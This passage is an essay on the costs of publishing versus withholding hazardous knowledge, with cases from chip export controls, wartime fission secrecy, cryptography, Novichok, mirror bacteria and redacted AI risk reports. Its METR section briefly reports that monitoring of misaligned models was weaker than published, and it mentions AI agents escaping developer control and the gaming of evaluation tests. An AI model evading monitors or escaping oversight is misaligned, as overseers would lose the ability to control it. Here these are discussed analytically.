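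Compute thresholds are unlikely to have caused the shift toward methods that use less training compute. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described distillation in 2015, eight years before the thresholds, and companies use it because a small model costs less to run for millions of customers. OpenAI introduced its first model built around longer reasoning in September 2024 because it did better on mathematics and code. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, mainly because OpenAI was getting better returns from the later stages of training. OpenAI sells its models in Europe and was already far above the European threshold, so using less compute did not reduce its legal obligations there. The European Commission has also made the threshold harder to avoid, since its 2025 guidelines count the compute a developer uses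 to generate artificial training data.

DeepSeek also had an obvious commercial reason to economise, but a different regulation, which kept it from legally buying the best American chips, may have affected it more.

### Nvidia's chips for China

Export controls on chips provide the clearest evidence that engineers design products around thresholds. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second and its processing score was at least 4,800. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second and a score of 4,992, from 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

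Nvidia could avoid the controls by making a chip that failed just one of the two conditions. By November it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had slower links, at 400 gigabytes a second. The company said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control". Slower links matter most when thousands of chips train one model together, and programmers can partly make up for them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, similarly cut-down versions of Nvidia's next chip, and described at length how its engineers had arranged the work to reduce traffic between chips.

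The Commerce Department closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the condition about links and relying on the processing score and a measure of performance relative to chip area. Many chips now required a licence if they scored 2,400 or more. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368, or 98.7% of the limit. It calculates far more slowly than the H100, on which it is based, but has more memory and reads it faster, so it runs trained models quite well. Nvidia had shifted its effort to features that the rule did not restrict, much as weapon makers can turn to chemicals that a treaty does not list.

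In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said that if a company redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" to let China do AI, she would control it "the very next day". But the government did not require a licence for Nvidia's H20 until April 2025. The requirement led Nvidia to expect a $5.5 billion charge for unsold stock and commitments. The government reversed this policy that summer, and in January 2026 it began to consider applications to sell the more powerful H200 case by case.

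Product specifications are public, so everyone can see how close these chips came to the limits, and Nvidia said openly why it made them. It is also unusually easy to tell what would have happened without the limits, because nobody would pay engineers to slow down the links on a chip that they could sell at full speed.

### Naming chips and denying them

The effect on Chinese investment is harder to measure, because Washington named a class of chips as important enough to control at the same time as it cut off the supply. A government might invest because it learned from the list which chips mattered, or because it could no longer buy the ones it needed.

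China was already spending heavily on chips before the 2022 rule. It set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and a second of 204 billion in 2019, the year Huawei launched its Ascend 910 AI chip. The third fund, set up in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. If it had grown by the same proportion as the second, it would have had about 300 billion. By that very crude estimate, the controls account for some 44 billion yuan, about an eighth of the third fund. Even the baseline is uncertain, because the second fund came a few months after the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist and may have been partly a response to that.

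Purchases of chipmaking equipment rose more sharply. According to SEMI, the industry's trade association, spending in China rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023 and almost $50 billion in 2024. The world total fell slightly in 2023, so a general boom does not explain that year's increase. But some buyers were stockpiling before further restrictions took effect, which brings spending forward without increasing it overall. Much of the equipment was also for making ordinary chips like those in cars and appliances.

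Chinese makers of AI chips gained customers as well. Cambricon reported revenue of 2.9 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had given its Chinese rivals energy and government support. He had reason to exaggerate because he wanted Washington to let Nvidia sell more chips, but Cambricon's sales are consistent with his account.

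Losing access to the chips explains these responses better than seeing them named on a control list. China had already made chips a priority in a 2015 industrial strategy and issued an AI plan in 2017, so its planners hardly needed an American regulation to learn that AI chips mattered. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Britain and France could read the same list, but they kept their access and mostly went on buying from Nvidia. The comparison is loose because they are allies of the United States with smaller chip industries, but naming alone did not set off a rush to copy the technology there.

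China's response also continued after the United States allowed sales of the H20 again in the summer of 2025. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Officials may have wanted to protect domestic firms that now had customers, or they may have expected the supply to stop again. In either case, renewed access did not return China's investment decisions to what they would have been if it had never lost access.

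## What withholding costs

An author who fears steering investment toward a danger can choose not to publish. That also does harm, usually to people who had no part in the decision. The best case for silence comes from nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940, when a few scientists tried to keep their results from Germany and may have slowed its atomic research.

### Szilard's campaign

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the evidence for nuclear fission in January 1939, so nobody could keep fission itself secret. Physicists did not yet know whether a splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. On 2 February, six months before the letter to Roosevelt, Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris suggesting that physicists might withhold their results on this question.

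Enrico Fermi, Szilard's colleague in New York, disliked the idea. Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought caution meant playing down the possibility of a bomb, while Szilard thought it meant assuming a bomb would work. Fermi gave way. In March the two New York teams found the extra neutrons and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

Joliot-Curie's team had found the neutrons too, and published in *Nature* on 18 March. He refused to join the agreement, and on 22 April his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Ministry that recent nuclear physics would probably make an enormously powerful explosive possible. The French paper may have prompted their letter, but a physicist in Göttingen alerted another ministry at about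 the same time, so German officials would probably have heard about the idea within weeks even without the paper.

Szilard's campaign succeeded only after the war began. In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send sensitive papers to a committee before printing them. Authors could keep their original submission dates, so they did not have to give up credit for discoveries they kept quiet.

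### The graphite result

The reactor these physicists had in mind needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite was cheap and plentiful, and in the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that it absorbed few enough neutrons to be promising. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. By Szilard's account Fermi lost his temper, but their senior colleague George Pegram sided with Szilard, and the result stayed secret.

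In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a leading experimental physicist in Heidelberg, measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons for a reactor. His sample was probably impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies sabotaged and bombed. American physicists started the first reactor, which used graphite, in December 1942, and the Germans never got one to sustain a chain reaction. The usual argument is that if Fermi had published his own graphite measurements, Bothe's colleagues would have seen that Bothe's result was wrong.

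Historians have good reasons to doubt that the secret mattered so much. Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) describes how another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, told German army officials that impurities could explain Bothe's result. The officials considered making purer graphite but decided it would cost too much when Norway could supply heavy water. Early in 1942 the army also concluded that nuclear weapons would not affect the war and reduced its role. Publication might have given Germany a reactor sooner, but a bomb would still have required a huge industrial effort, which Germany's leaders had declined to fund.

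Keeping the secret also did unusually little harm. A few physicists had to wait for recognition, but nobody needed the measurement to protect themselves. Even a small chance of delaying a German bomb probably outweighed that harm.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed the same silence. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, and they published a short report in the *Physical Review*. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, Flyorov went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and saw that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. In April he wrote to Stalin that this silence was the best evidence of intensive work abroad.

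The inference was correct, but its effect is uncertain. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) shows that Soviet spies had obtained details of the British bomb project by autumn 1941, which were much better evidence than a gap in a journal. In September 1942, the Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume, but it is unclear whether Stalin ever read Flyorov's letter. At most, the letter probably helped Soviet scientists argue for something intelligence officers were already urging.

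German physicists could have noticed the same gap, but those who thought they were ahead had little reason to wonder why the Americans had stopped publishing. When British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists in August 1945, several could hardly believe the news of Hiroshima.

Any damage from Flyorov's discovery fell on the United States. Its physicists might have limited it by continuing to publish harmless fission papers under familiar names, but many of them had moved to war work and had little time to write.

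One cost of withholding is that people may notice the silence and learn from it, as Flyorov did. Withholding has four other main costs: defenders stay unprepared, well-meaning researchers unknowingly run into the danger, regulators cannot name what is secret, and outsiders cannot check companies' and governments' claims.

### Defenders stay unprepared

Cryptographers publish their designs so that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) applies this reasoning to AI, warning that many flaws may go undetected unless developers are open about their algorithms and how they use them. It cites the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977. By its account, the tables that DES uses to scramble data created unnecessary risks, which led to the discovery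 of an attack called differential cryptanalysis.

Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, disclosed in 1994 that his team had known about the attack since 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After talks with the National Security Agency, IBM kept its reasons secret, because explaining them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost its lead in the field.

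Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, published the attack in 1990. For the previous 16 years, designers who didn't know about it had built ciphers without guarding against it. One of them, a 1987 Japanese cipher called FEAL, proved very weak. Secrecy protected DES but left users of other ciphers exposed to any intelligence agency that knew the attack. It also fed some critics' suspicion that the NSA had planted a weakness in DES's unexplained tables.

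A partial release would have been difficult. Critics would not have trusted a vague assurance from IBM, and IBM believed that explaining the tables would reveal the attack. The company could have warned other designers privately, but that would have given up the American advantage that the secret protected.

### Well-meaning researchers walk into the danger

Researchers can avoid a dangerous line of work only if they know it is dangerous. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, worked out that a reactor might produce a new element suitable for a bomb. He sent his paper to Szilard, asked whether to publish it, and agreed to wait, so it did not come out until 1946. But in June 1940 two physicists in California, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the discovery of neptunium, an element one step short of the one Turner had in mind, and British officials protested. An informal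 secrecy campaign could easily miss people who, unlike Turner, did not know whom to ask.

In a more recent example, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues at a small American company wrote in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 that they had used AI to look for medicines for years without considering that someone could misuse it, until a Swiss government laboratory invited them to speak on the subject. The scientists who warned in 2024 about mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, likewise published partly because colleagues were working toward creating them in good faith.

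In cases like these, the researchers lose time and everyone else bears the risk. A partial release would often be enough, because researchers need to know which direction to avoid and whom to consult, not how to cause harm. But even a short warning draws attention to the hazard. It also has to reach everyone who might stumble on the hazard, which is hard to do privately once a field has more than a few dozen laboratories.

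### Novichok and the treaty that did not list it

In the 1970s and 1980s, Soviet chemists secretly developed a family of nerve agents now known as Novichok. Vil Mirzayanov, who worked at the main institute in Moscow, decided to expose the programme while his government was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. He published a first article in October 1991 and a second, with the chemist Lev Fedorov, in *Moscow News* in September 1992, about two weeks after negotiators in Geneva finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russian police arrested him that October, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1994.

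The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so it covered Novichok from the start. But it also has schedules, which list chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors can check, and the Novichok agents were not on them. A country could therefore have made small amounts without triggering the routine checks that apply to older nerve agents.

Mirzayanov published the agents' chemical formulas in his memoir *State Secrets* in 2008. In an April 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later published, the State Department told American diplomats to avoid any substantive conversation about the book and to suggest leaving the subject to experts in national capitals. In 2013 scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty, reported that they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

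This reticence had a reasonable motive. Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo had shown that a private group could make a nerve agent, and an official debate would have directed other groups to Mirzayanov's book. But Russia had invented the agents, and after 2008 secrecy hid little from a trained chemist elsewhere, so its main effect was to keep the subject away from the people who wrote the rules.

On 4 March 2018, someone in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Hospital staff at first suspected an opioid overdose. On 12 March, Prime Minister Theresa May identified the poison as a Novichok agent and said that Russia was very probably responsible, which Russia denied. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman unconnected to them, died that July after contact with a discarded bottle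 of the poison. In November 2019, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add Novichok agents to its schedules of controlled chemicals, the first change to those lists since negotiators drew them up.

The silence most clearly harmed inspectors, who for more than 20 years had no routine authority over the agents, and countries whose doctors and laboratories had never heard of them. The evidence does not support blaming it for Sturgess's death. Whoever attacked the Skripals was breaking the treaty anyway, and listing the agents in a schedule would hardly have stopped them. British government scientists also recognised the poison within days, so the state's own specialists had prepared for it.

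Governments could have avoided much of that harm by giving inspectors information in confidence and telling hospitals about the symptoms and treatment, without revealing how to make the agents. By 2019 they had to name whole families of chemicals in a public document, which disclosed more than inspectors and hospitals had needed.

### METR and the evidence outsiders cannot see

Companies that build AI often hold the best evidence about its risks. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has tried to inform the public by reading companies' private material and publishing its opinion of it. Two of its reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 show how much a public summary can leave out.

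Anthropic published a redacted version of its August 2026 report on catastrophic risk and gave METR the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's claim that the risk from models with harmful aims of their own was low. They thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

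Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review and did neither. The public therefore learned that the published evidence was too favorable, but not why. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a list of things a monitor missed could help someone evade it. But it could still have reported how many failures it found, how serious they were and whether it had fixed them. Withholding that information harmed customers and legislators who relied on the public report. They would have overestimated the monitoring if METR had not corrected them.

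The November review was much more thorough. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

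That reason is a serious one. If Anthropic had found better ways to train models, publishing the details would have been a data hazard of the kind that steers rivals' work. But withholding left readers with much weaker evidence than METR had. The main public measure is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate that this index had been growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

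A reader who saw only those numbers could reasonably doubt that progress had doubled. METR's staff were more confident partly because of material they could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The bottlenecks are important because they affect whether research will keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted this analysis but prefers a redacted report to none. He also points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. METR was able to include the scores of unreleased models, which make that argument much harder to defend.

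Readers also have to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models, so METR cannot vouch for the company on that question.

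Some of what Anthropic left out in August would have been no use to a competitor. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic publicly acknowledged AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic's policy called for stronger precautions once research speed doubled, so anyone using the policy to judge whether those precautions were due needed to know how close the estimate was.

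This was not the first such problem. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. But companies can sometimes let evaluators publish nearly everything that matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its summary says that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions. That report dealt with the danger of AI agents escaping their developers' control, and evidence about that probably reveals fewer commercial secrets than evidence about how to speed up research.

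A compromise for the November review would have been to publish how many of the redacted measures pointed to an acceleration, and roughly how large, without explaining how Anthropic had achieved it. METR did publish a table describing the kinds of evidence it had seen and could not discuss. The table helps readers judge what is missing, but other developers can also infer from it that Anthropic has something worth finding. They can infer the same from the headline estimate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that estimate nationwide on the day it was published, so competitors learned of the acceleration while outside researchers could not examine most of the evidence for it.

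### A government testing framework that stays secret

Anthropic let an outside evaluator read its evidence, but the US government has been more secretive about its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. It says it finished the framework by 1 August 2026. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

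By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued for the framework's text, the names of the organisations that would get early access to models, and the legal authority for the scheme. The government released 132 pages of records that month, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knew what the framework contained. On 30 October the government withheld all the remaining records it had found, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as a September agreement with the nonprofit.

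Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the government's list of those records. The framework is seven pages long. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" who may use a model before its release. The government cites national security, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege, and says it cannot separate out any part for publication.

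*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues on behalf of Protect Democracy that officials now choose which companies can sell their products and which customers get access, with no oversight from Congress or the public. Allen represents one side of the lawsuit, but the worry is reasonable. A developer that has not seen the framework cannot tell whether it applies to a planned model, and a company that officials treat unfairly would struggle to show that they had not followed their own rules. Safety researchers cannot tell whether the tests are any good.

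The government could have a sound reason to withhold part of the framework, since developers could game its tests and thresholds. Hackers might also use the names of trusted partners to learn which companies had early access to a powerful model. Officials could still publish which kinds of model the framework covers, what they ask of developers, how long a review takes and what law they are relying on. It seems unlikely that all seven pages are too dangerous to release, but nobody outside the government can check. A judge could read the records in private and order the government to release parts of them. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the matter.

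## Weighing publication against silence

Publishing and staying silent both have drawbacks, and an author has to compare them before knowing how either would turn out. Making a rough estimate helps, mainly because the author has to state each guess separately, which lets other people dispute it.

### A simple estimate

Publication does harm if it leads a capable actor to start a dangerous programme sooner. The expected harm is

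H = m × y × d,

where m is the chance that publication newly moves a capable actor, y is the number of years by which it brings that actor's programme forward, and d is the damage the programme does each year. An actor that was already working on the capability, as 360 was before Mythos, does not count towards m. The expected benefit is

B = a × g × s,

where a is the chance that defenders act on the warning, g is the number of years they gain by hearing of the danger early, and s is the damage they avoid in each of those years.

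Suppose a researcher has written a report on how criminals could use AI against hospital computers. The figures here are invented. The researcher thinks there is a 3% chance that the report will lead a capable gang to attack five years earlier than it otherwise would, and that the attacks would cost $100 million a year. The expected harm is 0.03 × 5 × $100 million, or $15 million. The researcher also thinks there is a 30% chance that hospitals will act on the report and avoid $50 million of damage a year for two years. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 2 × $50 million, or $30 million. On these guesses, the researcher should publish.

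### Would the actor have found the idea anyway?

The guess of five years depends on how soon the gang would have had the idea without the report. If it has the same chance r of finding the idea in each year, its chance of finding it within n years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If others have a 6% chance each year of finding an unpublished idea, close to RAND's estimate for secret software flaws, their chance of finding it within five years is 1 − 0.94⁵, or 27%. At 20% a year, the top of the range for popular software, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Nobody has measured such rates for strategic ideas, so both are only illustrative.

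On average, the gang would take 1/r years to find the idea. If it would start attacking as soon as it found the idea, publication brings the attacks forward by that long. The table leaves the researcher's other guesses unchanged, including the expected benefit of $30 million.

| Yearly chance of finding the idea | Chance within five years | Average wait | Expected harm of publishing | Better choice |
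|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 27% | 16.7 years | $50 million | Silence |
| 10% | 41% | 10 years | $30 million | Neither |
| 20% | 67% | 5 years | $15 million | Publication |

In this example, raising the rediscovery rate from 6% to 20% changes whether the researcher should publish, but only because the danger lasts a long time. If new hospital software were going to stop these attacks in five years regardless, publication could add at most five years of attacks. It would add 4.4 years on average at the lower rate and 3.4 at the higher one, for an expected harm of $13 million or $10 million, and the researcher should publish either way.

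The table also assumes that the defenders' gain stays at two years. But an idea that is easy for criminals to find may be easy for hospitals to find too. If both sides' waiting times shrink in the same proportion, harm and benefit shrink together and the rediscovery rate does not affect the choice. An author therefore needs to know which side would have found the idea first, and how much sooner.

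The least certain input is m, the chance of moving someone. Publication is better than silence if m is below 1.8% at a 6% rediscovery rate, or below 6% at a 20% rate. No author can tell a 2% chance from a 6% chance. The historical cases do not help much, because historians write about warnings that someone may have acted on, and nobody records the ones that every dangerous reader ignored.

### What the estimate leaves out

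Some programmes would never have started without the document, and for those "years brought forward" has no natural limit. An author can instead use the number of years the programme would run. A small chance that the document creates a programme can matter as much as a large chance that it speeds one up. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the gang would have found the idea anyway, after five years on average, and a 10% chance that it never would have, in which case the attacks would run for 30 years. Then y is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30, or 7.5 years, and the expected harm rises by half, to $22.5 million.

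A yearly damage figure also makes little sense for a catastrophe that can happen only once. It is better to compare how much publication raises the chance of the catastrophe with how much it lowers it.

The estimate considers one actor in isolation, although one state's programme may prompt another state to follow. It also ignores every benefit of publication except protection from the danger. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, also set aside other benefits, including economic growth, scientific progress and public control over research. They therefore offer their method as one input to a decision about publishing.

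### When knowledge helps attackers more than defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether a given piece of published research would be more useful for causing harm or for preventing it. Each of the factors they considered is relevant to at least one input to the estimate. Shevlane later led the work on the 2023 list of nine dangerous capabilities.

| Factor | What to ask | Inputs it affects |
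|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession | Would this side have got the knowledge anyway, through its own work or from others? | y and g |
| Absorption and application | Will people on this side read it, understand it and have the means to use it? | m and a |
| Resources for finding a solution | How many more people will work on a defence? | a |
| Availability of a solution | Can any defence work against this danger? | s |
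| Cost of spreading the solution | Can one owner apply the fix, or must millions of people change what they do? | g and s |

The first two factors apply to attackers as well as defenders. Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This range depends on what the author releases. Finished code can extend it to beginners, and a deep scientific insight may extend it to experts. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers. For example, someone can use a published method for detecting fake articles to write fakes that evade it.

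Publishing a software flaw helps defenders because a patch can remove it completely. Publishing a flaw in a physical lock helps them much less. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each affected building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he had followed the customs of computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a repair. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders least, since knowing how to enrich uranium does not help anyone build a better shelter.

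AI research falls somewhere between these examples. By 2020, criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Because AI often imitates people, Shevlane and Dafoe expected defences against its misuse to require changes in social habits more often than changes in code. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. Their argument is stronger for fake voices than for AI that finds software flaws, because vendors can patch each flaw.

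Researchers often say that holding back a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude this argument. They advise authors to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise every group can use the others as an excuse. On their advice, the rate r in the estimate should include an attacker's own chance of discovery but not the chance that another researcher publishes. Believing that withholding is futile can also lead people to publish, which makes the belief true. After OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that holding it back was futile.

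### The unilateralist's curse

The students could undo OpenAI's decision without anyone's agreement. In a 2016 article, Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the person most optimistic about it decides for everyone, and that person is the most likely to be mistaken.

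Suppose that releasing a document would do more harm than good, and that five authors could each release it. Each independently has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding that release is beneficial. The chance that all five decide correctly is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 58%. With ten authors it would be 83%. The document will probably come out even if every author is careful and well-meaning.

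Real authors are not fully independent. They read the same papers and talk to the same people, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If their judgements always agreed, the chance of a wrong release would stay at 16% however many authors there were. The true figure usually lies between 16% and 58%.

If the five authors followed a majority vote, a wrong release would require at least three mistakes, which has a probability of about 3%. Giving each of them a veto would make a wrong release even rarer, but it would also make a beneficial release easier to block. If release were beneficial and each author had a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there would be a 58% chance that someone blocked it.

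The unilateralist's curse also affects estimates of harm and benefit. If only one author in a group wants to publish, that author probably has the most optimistic estimates, and should move them towards the others' before weighing harm against benefit. This advice assumes that the others have considered whether to publish, but some may be silent because they have never heard of the danger.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

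The warning about mirror bacteria in December 2024 is a good case for these tools because its authors explained in writing why they published. Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things mostly use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024) that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. It does not exist, but it might become possible in 10 to 30 years, according to RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026).

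The 38 authors also released a 299-page technical report. They asked funders to pledge not to support research towards mirror life and asked scientists to pause it, as the immunologists' association AAI (2025) reported.

The researchers who warned about mirror life had first spent years checking the idea in private. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, traces the inquiry to the foundation Open Philanthropy, which in 2019 began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to research biological risks, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman asked other specialists, and none of them found one. Through late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group invited experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten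 humanity's existence. Members of the group wrote their article in the second half of 2024. During that time they also briefed the White House, American research agencies, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore, but reached the Chinese government only indirectly.

This decision to publish was about as far as possible from one made by a lone optimist. But the 38 authors' judgements were not independent, because they had worked through the same evidence together, and people who thought the idea foolish were less likely to join.

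The technical report acknowledged that publication would draw attention to a potentially destructive development, but gave two reasons for going ahead. The first was to prevent accidents and well-intentioned development of mirror life, which many scientists had long hoped to create and several funders had supported. The second was to start building guardrails against misuse while the technical barriers were still high. The report added that the disclosure gave people who might want to cause harm "very little actionable information" for the near future, since creating mirror life within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project.

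There is good evidence for the first reason. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gathered about 30 biologists and ethicists to suggest research worth funding, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, a synthetic biologist who was there, told Ornes. The foundation funded early work, and public funders in China and Germany paid for major projects in mirror biology. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* quotes a participant in what seems to be the same workshop. That participant remembers 80 or 90 people and an earlier date, but agrees that nobody thought it was a bad idea. These scientists would probably have continued without a warning.

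The claim about malicious readers is also fairly convincing. The general idea was already public, since chemists had pointed out the danger in 1992 and *Wired* had repeated it in 2010, so the warning was mainly an attention hazard. Almost no one in 2024 was in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. A terrorist group could not use the information, and a state with enough scientists and money would have had little use for a weapon that might kill its own population. Two of the authors made a similar point in Think Global Health, although they thought an extremist group that wanted to cause as much harm as possible might want such a weapon.

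Their claim covers only the near future, but the warning will still be available when the work becomes easier. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, published a brief on mirror life. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the brief's conclusion that continued progress could widen "the range of actors who might attempt" to build a mirror organism. A reader in 2045 may need far fewer resources to build one than a reader in 2024, so the harm from publication depends heavily on whether the guardrails are in place by then.

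One of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors is whether a defence is available. Scientists could avoid the danger of mirror bacteria by not building them, and that defence is unusually easy to spread because only a few funders and laboratories were in a position to start the work. The factor seems to favour silence only if one considers defences after release. Glass told Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that he and his co-authors could not think of any countermeasure that would work well enough once a mirror bacterium was loose.

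### An estimate for mirror bacteria

An accident and an attack could cause the same catastrophe, so the size of the damage doesn't affect the comparison. Publication is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than it raises the chance of an attack.

These figures are again invented for illustration. Suppose that without the warning, the chance that well-meaning scientists build a mirror bacterium within 30 years is 20%, and that the warning cuts this to 5%. Suppose too that one in ten such projects would let the organism escape. The warning then removes 0.15 × 0.1, or 1.5 percentage points, of risk. If it also raises the chance of a successful attack from 0.5% to 1%, it adds half a point, and publication reduces the total risk by one point.

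Two inputs could easily reverse that result. Silence would be safer if fewer than one project in 30 would let the organism escape, because the warning would then remove less than half a percentage point of accident risk. Silence would also be safer if the warning raised the chance of an attack by more than 1.5 percentage points. But the calculation leaves out a possible benefit of publishing the warning. Well-meaning scientists who succeeded would publish their methods, which attackers could copy. By discouraging that research, the warning may lower the chance of an attack in the long run, even if it gives a few people the idea.

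### Was the alarm premature?

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, replied in *Nature* in September 2025 that a mirror organism is far beyond present science (Zhu, 2025). His group needed nearly four years to make one large fragment of a mirror-image protein, and nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary living cell from its parts. He compares early restrictions on research to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. Dozens of mirror-image molecules are under development as medicines, and he fears that funders would cut off useful work to prevent something that may never be possible.

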